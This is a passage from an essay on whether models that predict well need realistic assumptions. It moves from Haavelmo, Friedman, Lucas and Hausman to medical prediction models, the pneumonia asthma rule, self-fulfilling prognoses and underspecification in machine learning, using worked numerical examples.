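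Haavelmo borrowed the term "autonomy" from his colleague Ragnar Frisch to describe the degree to which a relation would still hold if other parts of the system changed. In principle, one could list every structure the economy might plausibly have and count how many satisfy the relation. A larger share means greater autonomy. The speed formula has very little autonomy because it depends on the engine, the road and the load all staying the same, while the laws of friction and heat have a great deal. A relation derived by combining others can never have more autonomy than the ones it came from.

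A relation with little autonomy can still hold for decades if nothing it depends on changes. Haavelmo compared the throttle formula to the three curves that Harvard forecasters published for speculation, business and money. The curves had seemed to follow one another at regular intervals. In November 1929, just after the stock market crash, the forecasters judged that a severe depression was outside the range of probability.

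Relying on the record can also lead economists to discard what they will need later. If nobody has driven the car uphill, a term for the slope of the road does not improve the formula, and a statistician who wants an economical model will leave it out. Haavelmo thought this happened often. Economic data tend to look simpler than theory suggests, so economists drop the parts of the theory that would have explained a later break. Box's advice to seek economical models should therefore be applied with some care, because the data can only show which terms were unnecessary in the tested conditions.

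Haavelmo offered no procedure for finding autonomous relations and called the search an art that depends on intuition and factual knowledge. The speed formula fits the flat-road data just as well as the two relations behind it, so mathematics alone cannot show which are more basic.

### Friedman's leaves and billiard players

The American economist Milton Friedman (1953) published the best-known defence of "it just needs to work" in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*. In textbook theory, a firm expands production until the cost of making one more unit equals the revenue from selling it. Some economists had asked businessmen whether they did this, and many answered that they priced at average cost. Friedman argued that these answers were almost useless for testing the theory. He compared this to testing theories of longevity by asking people in their eighties why they have lived so long.

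In his view, a theory exists to predict things that nobody has yet observed, and the only relevant test is to compare its predictions with experience. The predictions can be about the past, as long as the person making them doesn't know what happened. Checking whether the assumptions are realistic is not a further test. An important theory explains a lot with little, so it has to leave out almost everything about the situation and will be "descriptively false in its assumptions". He thinks economists should ask whether the assumptions are good enough approximations for their purpose, which they can learn only by seeing whether the theory predicts well.

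His first example is the law of falling bodies. In a vacuum, an object falls a distance

*s* = ½*gt*²

where *t* is the time in seconds and *g* is about 32 feet per second per second. The pressure of the air at sea level is 15 pounds per square inch, and Friedman pointed out that it makes no sense to ask whether 15 is close enough to zero without saying what is falling. The formula works for a compact ball that someone drops from a roof, but not for a feather. It also fails for a ball dropped from an aeroplane at 30,000 feet, where the air is much thinner. By the formula, the ball would fall the first 10,000 feet in 25 seconds and be moving at 800 feet a second, but a real ball reaches its top speed well before it lands. Someone who judged the formula by how closely the air resembled a vacuum would trust it more at 30,000 feet than on the roof, and would be wrong.

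Friedman then imagined a theory that each leaf on a tree chooses its position to get as much sunlight as possible, as if it knew the laws of optics and could move instantly to any free spot. The theory correctly predicts that in the northern hemisphere leaves are usually denser on the south side of a tree, and less so if something shades that side. Leaves don't know any optics, but this doesn't make the predictions worse. Similarly, one could predict an expert billiard player's shots by assuming that he solves the equations of motion before each one. He doesn't, but he wouldn't be an expert if his shots weren't close to the ones he would make by solving them.

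The theory of the firm works the same way. A firm whose decisions are far from the most profitable ones will tend to lose money and close. Those that survive will therefore behave roughly as if they had maximised their profits, even though their owners do not solve the economist's equations, and regardless of what they say in interviews. Friedman also thought that economists had used the assumption successfully on many practical problems, though he admitted that this evidence was hard to document.

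Friedman's position was more careful than the slogan. He wrote that the important problem is to specify the circumstances in which a formula works and how large its errors are in others, and he counted this as part of the theory. He also preferred the ordinary explanation that leaves grow where there is light because it belongs to a wider theory that people have tested on many other things, a reason Kepler and Duhem would both have approved of.

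But Friedman was wrong about how to find a theory's limits. He wrote that the kind of tree and the soil might determine where the leaf theory holds, but that the leaves' ability to move would not. Suppose a gardener turns a potted tree around in midsummer. If leaves could move instantly, they would be denser on the new sunny side by the afternoon. In fact they have to grow there, which takes weeks or longer. The false assumption gives a wrong prediction when someone turns the tree, though it did no harm while the tree stayed still. Someone who had compared the assumption with what leaves can do would have known where to expect the failure.

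### Simon's reply

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon answered Friedman at a meeting of economists in 1962 (reprinted in Daniel Hausman's anthology *The Philosophy of Economics*, 2007). Simon separated the claim that businessmen want to maximise profits and can work out how from the claim that market prices and quantities are the ones that maximise profits. Under Friedman's defence, the first claim can be false as long as the second is true.

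Simon objected that nobody had observed the claim about the market to be true, because an economist is no better able than the firm to work out which output would earn the most. Any good reason to believe the claim has to come from knowledge of how businessmen behave, and the evidence was that they cannot do the calculations. The argument from survival doesn't help, because nobody can tell which surviving firms are maximising their profits. Friedman could have answered that the theory also makes predictions people can check, such as how far a price rises after a tax. But those predictions would then be the evidence, and they cover much less than the theory does.

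Simon proposed a different rule for unrealistic assumptions. If real conditions are close enough to those a theory assumes, its conclusions will be approximately correct. The rule works for falling balls if one measures closeness to a vacuum by drag instead of air pressure. The size of the error depends on how large the drag is compared with the ball's weight, and drag increases with speed. A ball dropped from a roof never goes fast enough for drag to matter much, but a ball dropped from 30,000 feet does. The higher ball looks like a counterexample if one goes by air pressure, because it falls through air that is closer to a vacuum. One needs some knowledge of the mechanism to choose the right measure.

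### When people respond to the policy

In 1958 the London economist A. W. Phillips reported that in almost a century of British data, wages had risen faster when unemployment was low. Economists soon drew curves relating price inflation to unemployment, and some concluded that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. In 1976 Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that the models behind this advice could not support it, however well they forecast.

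Two lines are enough to show the problem:

output gap = 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

expected inflation = average inflation under the current policy

The output gap is the percentage by which production is above its normal level. Firms produce more when prices rise faster than they expected, because each one partly mistakes a general rise in prices for stronger demand for its own goods. Suppose the government has long kept inflation at about 2 percent, so people expect 2 percent. An economist who collects the figures will find that

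output gap = 0.5 × inflation − 1

This fits every year on record. It gives 1 percent above normal when inflation happens to be 4 percent, and 1 percent below when it is zero. If the government reads the formula as a list of choices, 6 percent inflation appears to offer output 2 percent above normal for as long as it likes. But once people see that the policy has changed, they expect 6 percent:

output gap = 0.5 × (6 − 6) = 0

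The government now has three times the inflation and no extra output. More data from the old policy would only have made the economist more confident in the formula, because it was accurate as long as the policy lasted.

The 0.5 can change as well. In Lucas's model it is proportional to the share of an unexpected price rise that sellers put down to demand for their own goods:

share = *τ*² / (*σ*² + *τ*²)

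where *τ*² is the variance of individual prices around the general level, and *σ*² is the variance of the general level itself. If the two are equal, sellers attribute half of the rise to their own market. If a new policy doubles the size of the swings in the general price level, *σ*² becomes four times as large and the share falls to a fifth. The 0.5 in the example would then become 0.2.

Taxes cause the same problem. In 1962 the United States introduced a tax credit that lowered the cost of new equipment to businesses, and two economists estimated the effect of such measures by assuming that firms would treat each change as permanent. Take a machine that costs $100, loses 15 percent of its value a year and ties up money at 14 percent interest. These are the rates Lucas used. Leaving other taxes aside, owning it for a year costs 14 + 15 = $29. A permanent 10 percent credit cuts all these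 figures by a tenth, which saves $2.90. If the credit lasts only one year, however, the firm buys the machine for $90 and still has something worth $85 a year later, when new ones cost $100 again. The year's cost is:

$12.60 interest + $5 loss of value = $17.60

This saves $11.40, almost four times as much, so firms will rush to buy. Lucas considered a credit that is typically unavailable for five years and then available for one. Firms also hold back in the years without it, and he calculated that introducing the credit would have about 4.5 times the effect the standard method predicts. He thought a more realistic delay in investment would reduce this figure somewhat.

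Lucas thought the forecasters' methods worked well for forecasting but were irrelevant to choosing a policy. Forecasters often ignored data from before 1947, re-estimated their equations and shifted them up or down to correct for recent errors. This resembles what Newcomb called a makeshift in the almanac office. If the numbers in an equation drift a little each quarter, a forecaster who keeps correcting them can predict the next quarter well, but the equation is useless for calculating a policy's effects over twenty years because the drift has no limit.

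The 1970s seemed to prove him right. In 1975 unemployment in the United States was 8.5 percent and inflation about 9 percent, a combination that the old curve did not allow. Friedman and Edmund Phelps had predicted in the late 1960s that the curve would shift if people came to expect inflation. They reached that prediction by thinking about what workers and firms would do, although Friedman could fairly say that he was only using a theory that predicted better. Keynesian economists replied that the crisis had other causes, and the price of oil did roughly quadruple in 1973 and 1974, so the decade is not a clean test.

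Lucas's account of the mechanism has weaknesses too. Governments publish price indexes every month, so it is hard to see why sellers would confuse general inflation with demand for their own goods for very long. But his main argument depends only on the facts that expectations affect behaviour and that policy affects expectations. He thought economists could estimate the effect of a policy that follows a simple rule people understand, but he saw no reason to hope that they could accurately forecast the effect of a one-off measure.

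### Why look under the hood?

Hausman took up Friedman's argument again in a short essay of 1992, "Why Look Under the Hood?" He accepted, for the sake of argument, that economists care only about predicting the things their theory is meant to explain. He thought many economists had been persuaded by reasoning like this, which Friedman never quite sets out:

1. A good theory correctly predicts the things it is meant to explain.
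2. So the only test of a theory is whether it correctly predicts those things.
3. So nothing else about it matters, including whether its assumptions are realistic.

He then applied the same reasoning to a used car:

1. A good used car drives safely, economically and comfortably.
2. So the only test of a used car is whether it drives that way.
3. So nothing a mechanic finds by opening the hood matters.

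Hausman compared this conclusion to judging a used car only by a test drive. A good car is one that drives well, but it doesn't follow that a buyer should ignore the engine. Opening the hood would be pointless if the buyer could easily observe everything the car would ever do, but a test drive shows only a small part of that. The state of the engine is evidence about how the car will run later. In the same way, people use theories when they don't already know whether the predictions are right, so evidence about the assumptions is evidence about the predictions.

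Hausman accepted that some faults don't matter. A broken air conditioner doesn't matter much in Alaska, and the false assumption that goods are infinitely divisible doesn't matter in a market for grain. He thought inspection was most useful when a car has broken down or when its owner wants to use it in new circumstances. It is less useful for a friend's old Mustang that has run without trouble for seven years. Theories don't wear out, but they can fail suddenly if nobody knows their limits. Hausman added that an economic study is much harder to interpret than a test drive, so it is more important for economists to examine their assumptions.

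### Whether the mechanic knows engines

The argument assumes a mechanic who can tell a sound engine from a bad one. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 used cars will break down within a year. All 800 sound cars pass a test drive, and so do 140 of the bad ones, so a buyer who relies on the test drive has a 15 percent chance of getting a bad car. The buyer then hires one of these mechanics:

| Mechanic | Sound cars approved | Bad cars approved | Chance that an approved car is bad |
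|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 720 of 800 | 28 of 140 | 4% |
| Approves half at random | 400 of 800 | 70 of 140 | 15% |
| Approves clean engines, which dealers wash to hide faults | 320 of 800 | 112 of 140 | 26% |

The figures are invented, but they show that an inspection can leave a buyer worse off if the inspector looks at the wrong things. Gilbert's theory of the compass had a similar effect by giving people a reason to doubt Borough's correct measurement.

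Friedman's objection to questioning businessmen makes most sense as a complaint that interviews are an unreliable way to learn how firms decide. People often cannot explain how they do what they do well, so a billiard player's wrong account of his skill is no reason to expect him to play badly. Hausman's argument shows that facts about how firms decide would be relevant evidence, but not that interviews are a good way to find them.

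A defender of "it just needs to work" might point out that a buyer can only choose a mechanic by results, by checking whether the cars he approved ran better than the ones he rejected. This is also a test of predictions, but the results come from other cars. A skilled mechanic has seen thousands of engines and can use that experience to judge a car that has never been up a mountain. Repeated test drives around the block can't provide this information.

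Economists are in a weaker position because there are few economies, and nobody can take one apart and test its parts separately. They can still study some of the parts, such as how people save when their income changes. But even an expert with an excellent theory can misdiagnose a new problem, as Le Verrier did with Mercury's orbit.

### Gears and what they cost

Writers on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, have had much the same argument. John Wentworth's *Gears vs Behavior* (2019) imagines a closed box with a crank on one side and a wheel on the other. Hundreds of teams compete to predict the wheel's rotation from the crank's, and their programs are tested on measurements they haven't seen. The winning program predicts the wheel almost perfectly, but it can't be used to tell whether the box holds three gears or five, because both would turn the wheel the same way.

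Wentworth calls a model "gears-level" if opening the box could prove it wrong even though all its predictions about the wheel were right. He says such a model helps if someone attaches a motor that turns the crank faster than any hand could, or flips a previously untouched switch that disconnects the gears. The hidden measurements can't be used to predict the effect of either change, because they, like the rest, were taken with the box cranked by hand and the switch untouched.

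Wentworth thinks neither change would be a problem for someone who knows what the gears look like, but this is too optimistic about the motor. A drawing of the gears shows the ratio between crank and wheel, but not the speed at which the teeth will break or the bearings overheat. Predicting that requires knowing what the gears are made of. Knowledge of a mechanism helps in new conditions only if it covers the parts those conditions strain.

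We can sometimes learn about the inside of the box without opening it. If the wheel's movement never depends on how someone turned the crank a moment earlier, the box probably contains no heavy flywheel. Wentworth also describes a pair of dice that the Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf rolled 20,000 times in the nineteenth century. The physicist E. T. Jaynes later explained the small biases in the results by considering how dice are made. He expected the last cut to be the least accurate, leaving one of the three axes slightly too long or too short. He also expected faces with more pips to come up slightly more often, because drilling the pips removes weight. Wolf's results fitted both ideas, with the 3–4 axis of the white die a little short, which anyone who found the dice could check with callipers. But Jaynes could not have reached this explanation from the rolls without already knowing something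 about dice.

Wentworth accepts that people can do without gears if they have plenty of data and nothing important is going to change. He has also compared knowledge of gears to a capital investment, because it takes more work at the start and is worthwhile only with repeated use. In a maze, for example, a person can try paths and turn back at dead ends, or can first search for a long unbroken wall with a single gap that every route from one side to the other must pass through. If finding the wall takes half an hour and saves six minutes on each route, it takes five routes to make up the time spent searching, so the search isn't worthwhile for someone who has to cross the maze only once.

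This gives the defender a better argument than Friedman's. Inspection may provide relevant evidence and still not be worth paying for, especially if mistakes do little damage and are easy to correct. The argument is weaker when one failure could cost more than many years of inspections, or when the person who saves money by skipping them isn't the one who bears the losses.

### Frameworks that people know are false

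*In praise of fake frameworks* (2017), by another LessWrong writer, Valentine, recommends using ideas that one believes to be wrong in some important way. Hausman's mechanic would probably reject this advice. For example, people commonly divide others into introverts and extroverts. Psychologists have found that the traits involved do go together, but people seem to fall along a continuous scale rather than into two groups. Valentine points out that researchers would not have studied the scale without the cruder idea, and that many useful ideas will never be researched.

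Valentine advises assuming that such an idea is false and using it anyway, in a mental "sandbox" that keeps it apart from one's beliefs. Valentine learned the martial art aikido from teachers who told students to "extend ki", a kind of energy that has no place in physics. Following the instruction improved Valentine's movements, but it took more than a decade to find an explanation in terms of body mechanics and how the brain plans movement. In a later comment, Valentine wrote that students still learn the skill better from talk of ki than from the correct explanation, just as choir singers may hit high notes more easily if they imagine landing on them from above.

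Navigators do the same when they picture the celestial sphere, also without harm. But the aikido student also finds out within seconds whether a movement has worked. Someone who uses a false idea about introverts to choose staff doesn't see how the people he turned down would have done. Knowing that the idea is false might make him more cautious, but he still won't know which of his decisions to distrust. Valentine admits that there is no way to know in advance which parts of an intuition are wrong, and offers no better method than trying to keep it in the sandbox.

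### Adequate for what?

Wendy Parker's adequacy-for-purpose view is a more useful way to frame these disagreements. It judges a model by how well it serves a stated use. In *Model Evaluation*, Parker (2020) distinguishes between a model that would achieve the purpose on one occasion and a model that is very likely to achieve it on occasions of a certain kind. Columbus's map was adequate for finding land in 1492 only in the first sense, because it happened to work once. Adequacy also depends on the user. Even an accurate table is no good to a pilot who needs his latitude in ten minutes if it takes an expert an hour to use.

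The view explains how a model can be good for one purpose and bad for another. The throttle formula is adequate for keeping to a speed on a flat road but not for repairing the car. The Phillips curve may have been adequate for forecasting next year's inflation under an unchanged policy, but it was inadequate for choosing a new policy. Parker gave an example from climate science in a talk, *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022). After doubts arose about some of the latest generation of climate models, scientists gave them less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but kept using them to estimate some other variables.

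The philosophers Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright go further. In *What's so special about empirical adequacy?*, they argue that a theory can be wrong in most of its predictions and still be the right one to use, just as someone who wants to cut bread should buy a bread knife, not a Swiss Army knife that costs more and cuts bread less well. Van Fraassen insists on theories that are right about everything observable. Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright see only one good reason to do so, which is to be able to pick any theory for any prediction without having to think. They compare this to driving hundreds of miles to a store that sells everything, to avoid having to remember that the butcher doesn't sell sweaters.

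The comparison leaves out how the shopper knows what the butcher sells. Shops have signs, but a model seldom comes with a reliable list of the jobs it can do, and its maker may never meet its users. *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose* (Bokulich and Parker, 2021) applied the adequacy-for-purpose view to scientific data. Wallis (2026) raises this problem in a reply, *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, using an example from research on microbes to argue that a gap between the producers and users of data can make adequacy for purpose a poor way to evaluate the data. Sixteenth-century printers left pilots with the same difficulty when they sold tables of the Sun's declination without dates.

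Parker's view therefore supports only part of "it just needs to work". A false model may still be the best tool for a job, but the claim that it works is incomplete unless it specifies for what, for whom and under which conditions. Adequacy is also a claim about future uses, so Hausman's mechanic can contribute evidence for it if he understands engines. Parker's later handbook chapter, also called *Model Evaluation* (2024), lists some obstacles to judging adequacy, including a shortage of observations and models whose workings are hard to follow.

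People may state a model's purpose too late. After any failure, a defender can say that nobody meant the model for that sort of case, and Friedman's phrase about the phenomena a theory "is designed to explain" is loose enough to allow this. If a theory of the firm fails for small firms, its defenders can call it a theory of large ones, and the failure no longer counts against it. The remedy is to write down the use, the conditions and the largest acceptable error before relying on the model. The Board of Longitude did this when it made William Harrison declare the watch's rate before he sailed for Barbados.

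## Accurate predictions that mislead once people act on them

Even a carefully stated purpose can be ambiguous. "To predict which pneumonia patients will die" might refer to patients who get the usual care or to patients whose care will change because of the prediction. A model can be right about patients under the usual care and badly wrong about the same patients once doctors act on its predictions.

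### Seeing and doing

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a notation for this difference. P(*y*|*x*) is the probability of *y* when people observe *x*, and P(*y*|do(*x*)) is the probability of *y* when someone makes *x* happen. In the example of the neighbour and her car, P(out | empty drive) is high. If someone tows the car away, the probability that she is out is P(out | do(empty drive)), which equals the share of the time she is out anyway.

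Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, give the example of students who spend the least time on problem sets and get the highest grades. Struggling students shouldn't conclude that they ought to work less, because the pattern may arise from able students needing less time. Suppose half of a class is strong and half is weak, with these invented figures:

| Students | Share who spend little time | Pass rate with little time | Pass rate with a lot of time |
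|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 80% | 85% | 95% |
| Weak | 20% | 30% | 50% |

More work helps both kinds of student. To find the pass rate that people observe, one weights each figure by the mix of students who chose that amount of work. To find the pass rate if a teacher sets the amount, one weights by the mix in the whole class. With *z* standing for strong or weak:

P(pass | *x*) = Σ P(pass | *x*, *z*) P(*z* | *x*)

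P(pass | do(*x*)) = Σ P(pass | *x*, *z*) P(*z*)

| Time spent | Observed pass rate | Pass rate if the teacher sets the time |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 30 = 74% | 0.5 × 85 + 0.5 × 30 = 57.5% |
| A lot | 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 50 = 59% | 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 50 = 72.5% |

The figures correctly predict that students who study little are more likely to pass, but a teacher who used them to set homework would wrongly conclude that assigning less of it helps. Records of a million more students would make the 74 and the 59 more precise without correcting that mistake. As Lange and Kording point out, getting from one column to the other requires either knowledge of what else affects the result or a different kind of data, such as data from an experiment.

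Medical models in real use can mislead people who act on their predictions. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that estimates the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease, based on the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a certain 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medicine, it gives a risk of 15 percent. If her doctor changes the entry for the medicine to "no", the estimate falls to 11 percent. Doctors prescribe the medicine to people who already have health problems, and the model leaves out some of those problems, such as an earlier diagnosis of high blood pressure, so the lower estimate doesn't mean she should stop taking the medicine.

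### The asthma rule

In the best-known case, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) wanted to identify as many pneumonia patients as possible who could safely stay at home, which is cheaper and usually more comfortable. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* used the records of 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals, with 46 facts about each, including age, temperature, blood tests and whether the patient had asthma. The researchers built models with eight methods, using 9,847 of the patients, and tested them on the other 4,352.

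All eight models predicted survival well. Of the 30 percent of patients each model ranked most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5 percent died. The models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other across the range the researchers examined.

Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, according to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). The paper measures accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On one set of records, neural networks scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard formula that adds up weighted risk factors. On the set with 14,199 patients, they were ahead by about 0.02.

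One of the less accurate methods produced rules that people could read, and one rule was that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a first-hand account, describes how the team asked the doctors about this rule. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients. Caruana (2017) added in a later talk that people with asthma also tend to seek help sooner.

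The rule therefore correctly described asthmatics' risk of death under the care that hospitals were giving them. The researchers needed to know what would happen if a doctor sent an asthmatic home, but their records could not show this because every patient in them was in hospital.

The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as leaving asthma out of the data, but rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed correcting. Pregnant women, for example, might also have survived more often because they got extra care. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could see and change the weight on asthma.

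In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to the same records with a type of model in which the effect of each risk factor can be plotted on a separate graph. It scored 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression, so in this case the readable model was no less accurate. The graphs again showed a lower risk for patients with asthma. They also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. The researchers suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care.

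Inspecting a model this way depends on readers who know some medicine. Nothing in the records showed that the asthma rule was dangerous, and the rule improved the model's test score. People questioned it because they knew what asthma does to the lungs. An equally misleading but less surprising pattern could have passed the same inspection, as the lung disease and chest pain patterns apparently did for two decades.

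### What following the model would do

Some invented figures show how much harm the rule could cause. Suppose a hospital treats 10,000 pneumonia patients a year, of whom 1,000 have asthma. The asthmatics go to intensive care, where 5 percent of them die, compared with 10 percent of the other patients. Without intensive care, 25 percent of the asthmatics would die.

A model trained on these records predicts a 5 percent risk for asthmatics and a 10 percent risk for everyone else, and both figures are correct. If the hospital decides to treat patients at home when their predicted risk is below 8 percent, it will send home only the asthmatics.

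| Patients | Deaths before | Deaths after |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 with asthma | 50 | 250 |
| 9,000 without asthma | 900 | 900 |
| Total | 950 | 1,150 |

The hospital has used a perfectly accurate model to send home the patients who most needed to stay, and 200 more people die each year as a result. The hospital needed the probability that a patient with asthma would die if sent home, P(death | asthma, do(send home)), which is 25 percent, but it used P(death | asthma).

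The failure would be easy to see, because the hospital expected 50 deaths among asthmatics and got 250. The usual remedy is to retrain the model on newer data. But if the hospital retrains it every year on the previous year's records, the second version will predict a 25 percent death rate for asthmatics, and the hospital will send them back to intensive care. Their death rate will then return to 5 percent, the third version will predict that rate, and the hospital will send them home again, even though each version describes the previous year correctly.

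### Harm that leaves the accuracy intact

A model can also harm patients without any loss of measured accuracy. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical centre that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the centre decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these were the patients it was helping.

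Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind. These survival figures are invented:

| Tumour | Alive after six months, everyone treated | Alive after six months, model in use |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing | 40 | 20 |

With only two groups, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours and the share of non-survivors who had fast-growing ones.

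before: ½ × (60/100 + 60/100) = 0.60

after: ½ × (60/80 + 80/120) ≈ 0.71

Twenty more patients have died within six months, and the model now separates survivors from non-survivors better than before. The patients who lost the treatment already had the worse prospects, so their extra deaths fit the model's ranking.

van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when this happens in a simple setting. Patients differ in one yes-or-no characteristic, doctors used to treat either everyone or no one, and under the model they treat only one of the two groups. The mix of patients stays the same, and neither survival nor death is certain in either group. If doctors treat the patients with the better prospects, and the treatment never lowers anyone's chance of survival, the AUC cannot fall after the hospital starts using the model. This is true however accurate or inaccurate the model was to begin with. The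 model does harm if it leads doctors to withdraw a treatment from a group that benefits from it, or to give one to a group that it hurts.

A change in the AUC can therefore be good or bad news, depending on what doctors did before:

| Patients treated under the model | Treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those likely to do well | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Those likely to do well | No one | Benefit | Harm |
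| Those likely to do badly | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Those likely to do badly | No one | Harm | Benefit |

Care changes for only one group, so a rising AUC means either that the group with better prospects has improved or that the other has got worse. The earlier policy shows which group changed. In the last row, a model might identify people at high risk of a heart attack, who then start taking an effective drug. Fewer of them have heart attacks, so they become harder to tell apart from everyone else and the AUC falls. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might then withdraw a model that was helping patients.

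Another common check is calibration, which compares predicted risks with actual rates. It would reveal a change in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicted that 40 percent of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 20 percent did. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that researchers check calibration much less often than discrimination, which the AUC measures. They also prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has made no difference to patients, either because nobody's treatment changed or because it changed only where treatment has no effect.

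Retraining would make the harm harder to see. A new version fitted to the 60 and 20 percent survival rates would be perfectly calibrated, keep the AUC of 0.71 and give the same advice. It would do well on both checks while patients with fast-growing tumours still went without radiotherapy.

This result shows that such harm is possible but doesn't establish how common it is. Van Amsterdam and colleagues used no patient data, though in their simulations harmful models sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1 without unusually strong treatment effects. They also point to a real practice with the same structure, in which doctors use prognostic scores in small-cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with poor prospects, assuming that more treatment would be futile.

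If doctors stop giving a treatment to an entire group of patients, they can no longer learn whether it would help them. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that refuses a form of artificial lung support to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10 percent. The technology might later improve enough to save some of these patients, but the hospital's records would never show it. The deaths that follow cannot confirm even a correct prediction, because those patients would have died without the treatment whether or not the prediction was correct.

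The Board of Longitude could judge Harrison's watch by its accuracy because the watch's readings couldn't change the longitude of Barbados. Acting on a medical model's predictions can change patients' outcomes, so a hospital has to measure those outcomes. Comparing survival before and after the hospital adopts a model is a start, but other things may have changed at the same time. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial in which only some caregivers, chosen at random, have access to the model. The difference between the two groups' patient outcomes is the effect of using the model, and measuring it requires no knowledge of how the model works. "It just needs to work" is therefore partly right, provided that "work" means that patients do better. The same researchers think that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI focuses too much on predictive performance.

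Developers can also build a model that estimates each patient's risk with and without the treatment, which van Geloven and colleagues call "prediction under interventions". This requires either randomised trials, which are often too small for detailed predictions, or ordinary records. Developers who use ordinary records must assume that everything that affected both the choice of treatment and the outcome was measured. Researchers cannot confirm this from the records, so doctors have to judge it from what they know about how they and their colleagues choose treatments.

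### Equal scores, different models

Conditions can also change for reasons unrelated to the model. Many different models can get the same test score but behave differently under the new conditions. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this underspecification, because the data and the training method do not determine which of those models the developer will get.

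One of their illustrations is an epidemic. In a standard model, each infected person infects β others a day at first, and a fraction γ of the infected recover each day. Early on, the number of cases grows in proportion to e^((β − γ)*t*), so the early figures reveal only the difference between β and γ. Here are two invented possibilities with the same difference:

| | Slow recovery | Fast recovery |
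|---|---|---|
| β | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| γ | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Time for cases to double at first | 3.5 days | 3.5 days |
| Average time infectious | 10 days | 2.5 days |
| Share of people eventually infected | 94% | 58% |
| Share to vaccinate beforehand to prevent an epidemic | 67% | 33% |

Both versions fit the first weeks of case counts equally well, but a government that picked the wrong one could vaccinate half as many people as it needed to. More early case counts would hardly help distinguish them. A doctor who knows whether patients stay infectious for ten days or for two and a half could tell which version is right.

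Neural networks have millions of adjustable numbers instead of two, which leaves far more room for this. In one experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used to start the training. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged about 76 percent correct, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. In a stress test on deliberately pixelated photographs, the average fell to about 20 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Some copies were much more accurate than others on the pixelated photographs, but a developer could not have identified them from their ordinary test scores.

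Developers can sensibly respond by adding stress tests and choosing the copy that does best, but the tests cover only the changes they have thought of. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) proposes measuring the problem by training a series of deliberately different models on the same data. The more models a developer can train this way, the further the data are from determining a single answer. The paper concludes that training a model to make the fewest errors on average cannot guarantee good results in new conditions, and that developers need to add information about the task.

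Economists who use language models to read documents face a related problem. Using data from finance and politics, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) found in *Large Language Models* that seemingly harmless choices, such as which model to use or how to word the request, could change an estimated effect's size, statistical significance and even its sign. They recommend that people carefully label a small sample of the documents so that researchers can measure the model's errors and correct for them. This gives reliable estimates without requiring researchers to know how the model works, as long as the sample represents the documents in the study.

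### Umbrellas and rain dances

A defender of "it just needs to work" can reply that many decisions don't require knowing how an action affects the outcome. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares two people. One, facing a drought, is deciding whether to pay for a rain dance, so she needs to know whether dancing causes rain. The other sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella, so he only needs to know how likely it is to rain.

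They express the difference in a formula. Let *X* be the action, *Y* the outcome and π the benefit to the person deciding. The effect of a little more of the action is:

dπ/d*X* = ∂π/∂*X* + (∂π/∂*Y*) × (∂*Y*/∂*X*)

The term ∂π/∂*X* is what the action is worth if the outcome stays the same. For an umbrella, this depends on whether it rains, so its owner needs a forecast. The rest of the formula is the action's effect on the outcome, multiplied by how much the outcome matters. This part is zero for an umbrella because it has no effect on the rain. A rain dance doesn't keep anyone dry directly, so any value it has must come from changing the weather.

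People can tell which kind of decision they face by asking whether the action would change what the model predicts. Navigation is an umbrella problem, because a ship's course does not affect the stars. Hospital admission is a rain dance problem, because it is meant to change whether the patient dies, though unlike a rain dance it often works. The same model can serve both kinds of decision. Caruana (2022) considers the pneumonia model good for health insurers, who want to know how patients will do under existing care, but says it needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments.

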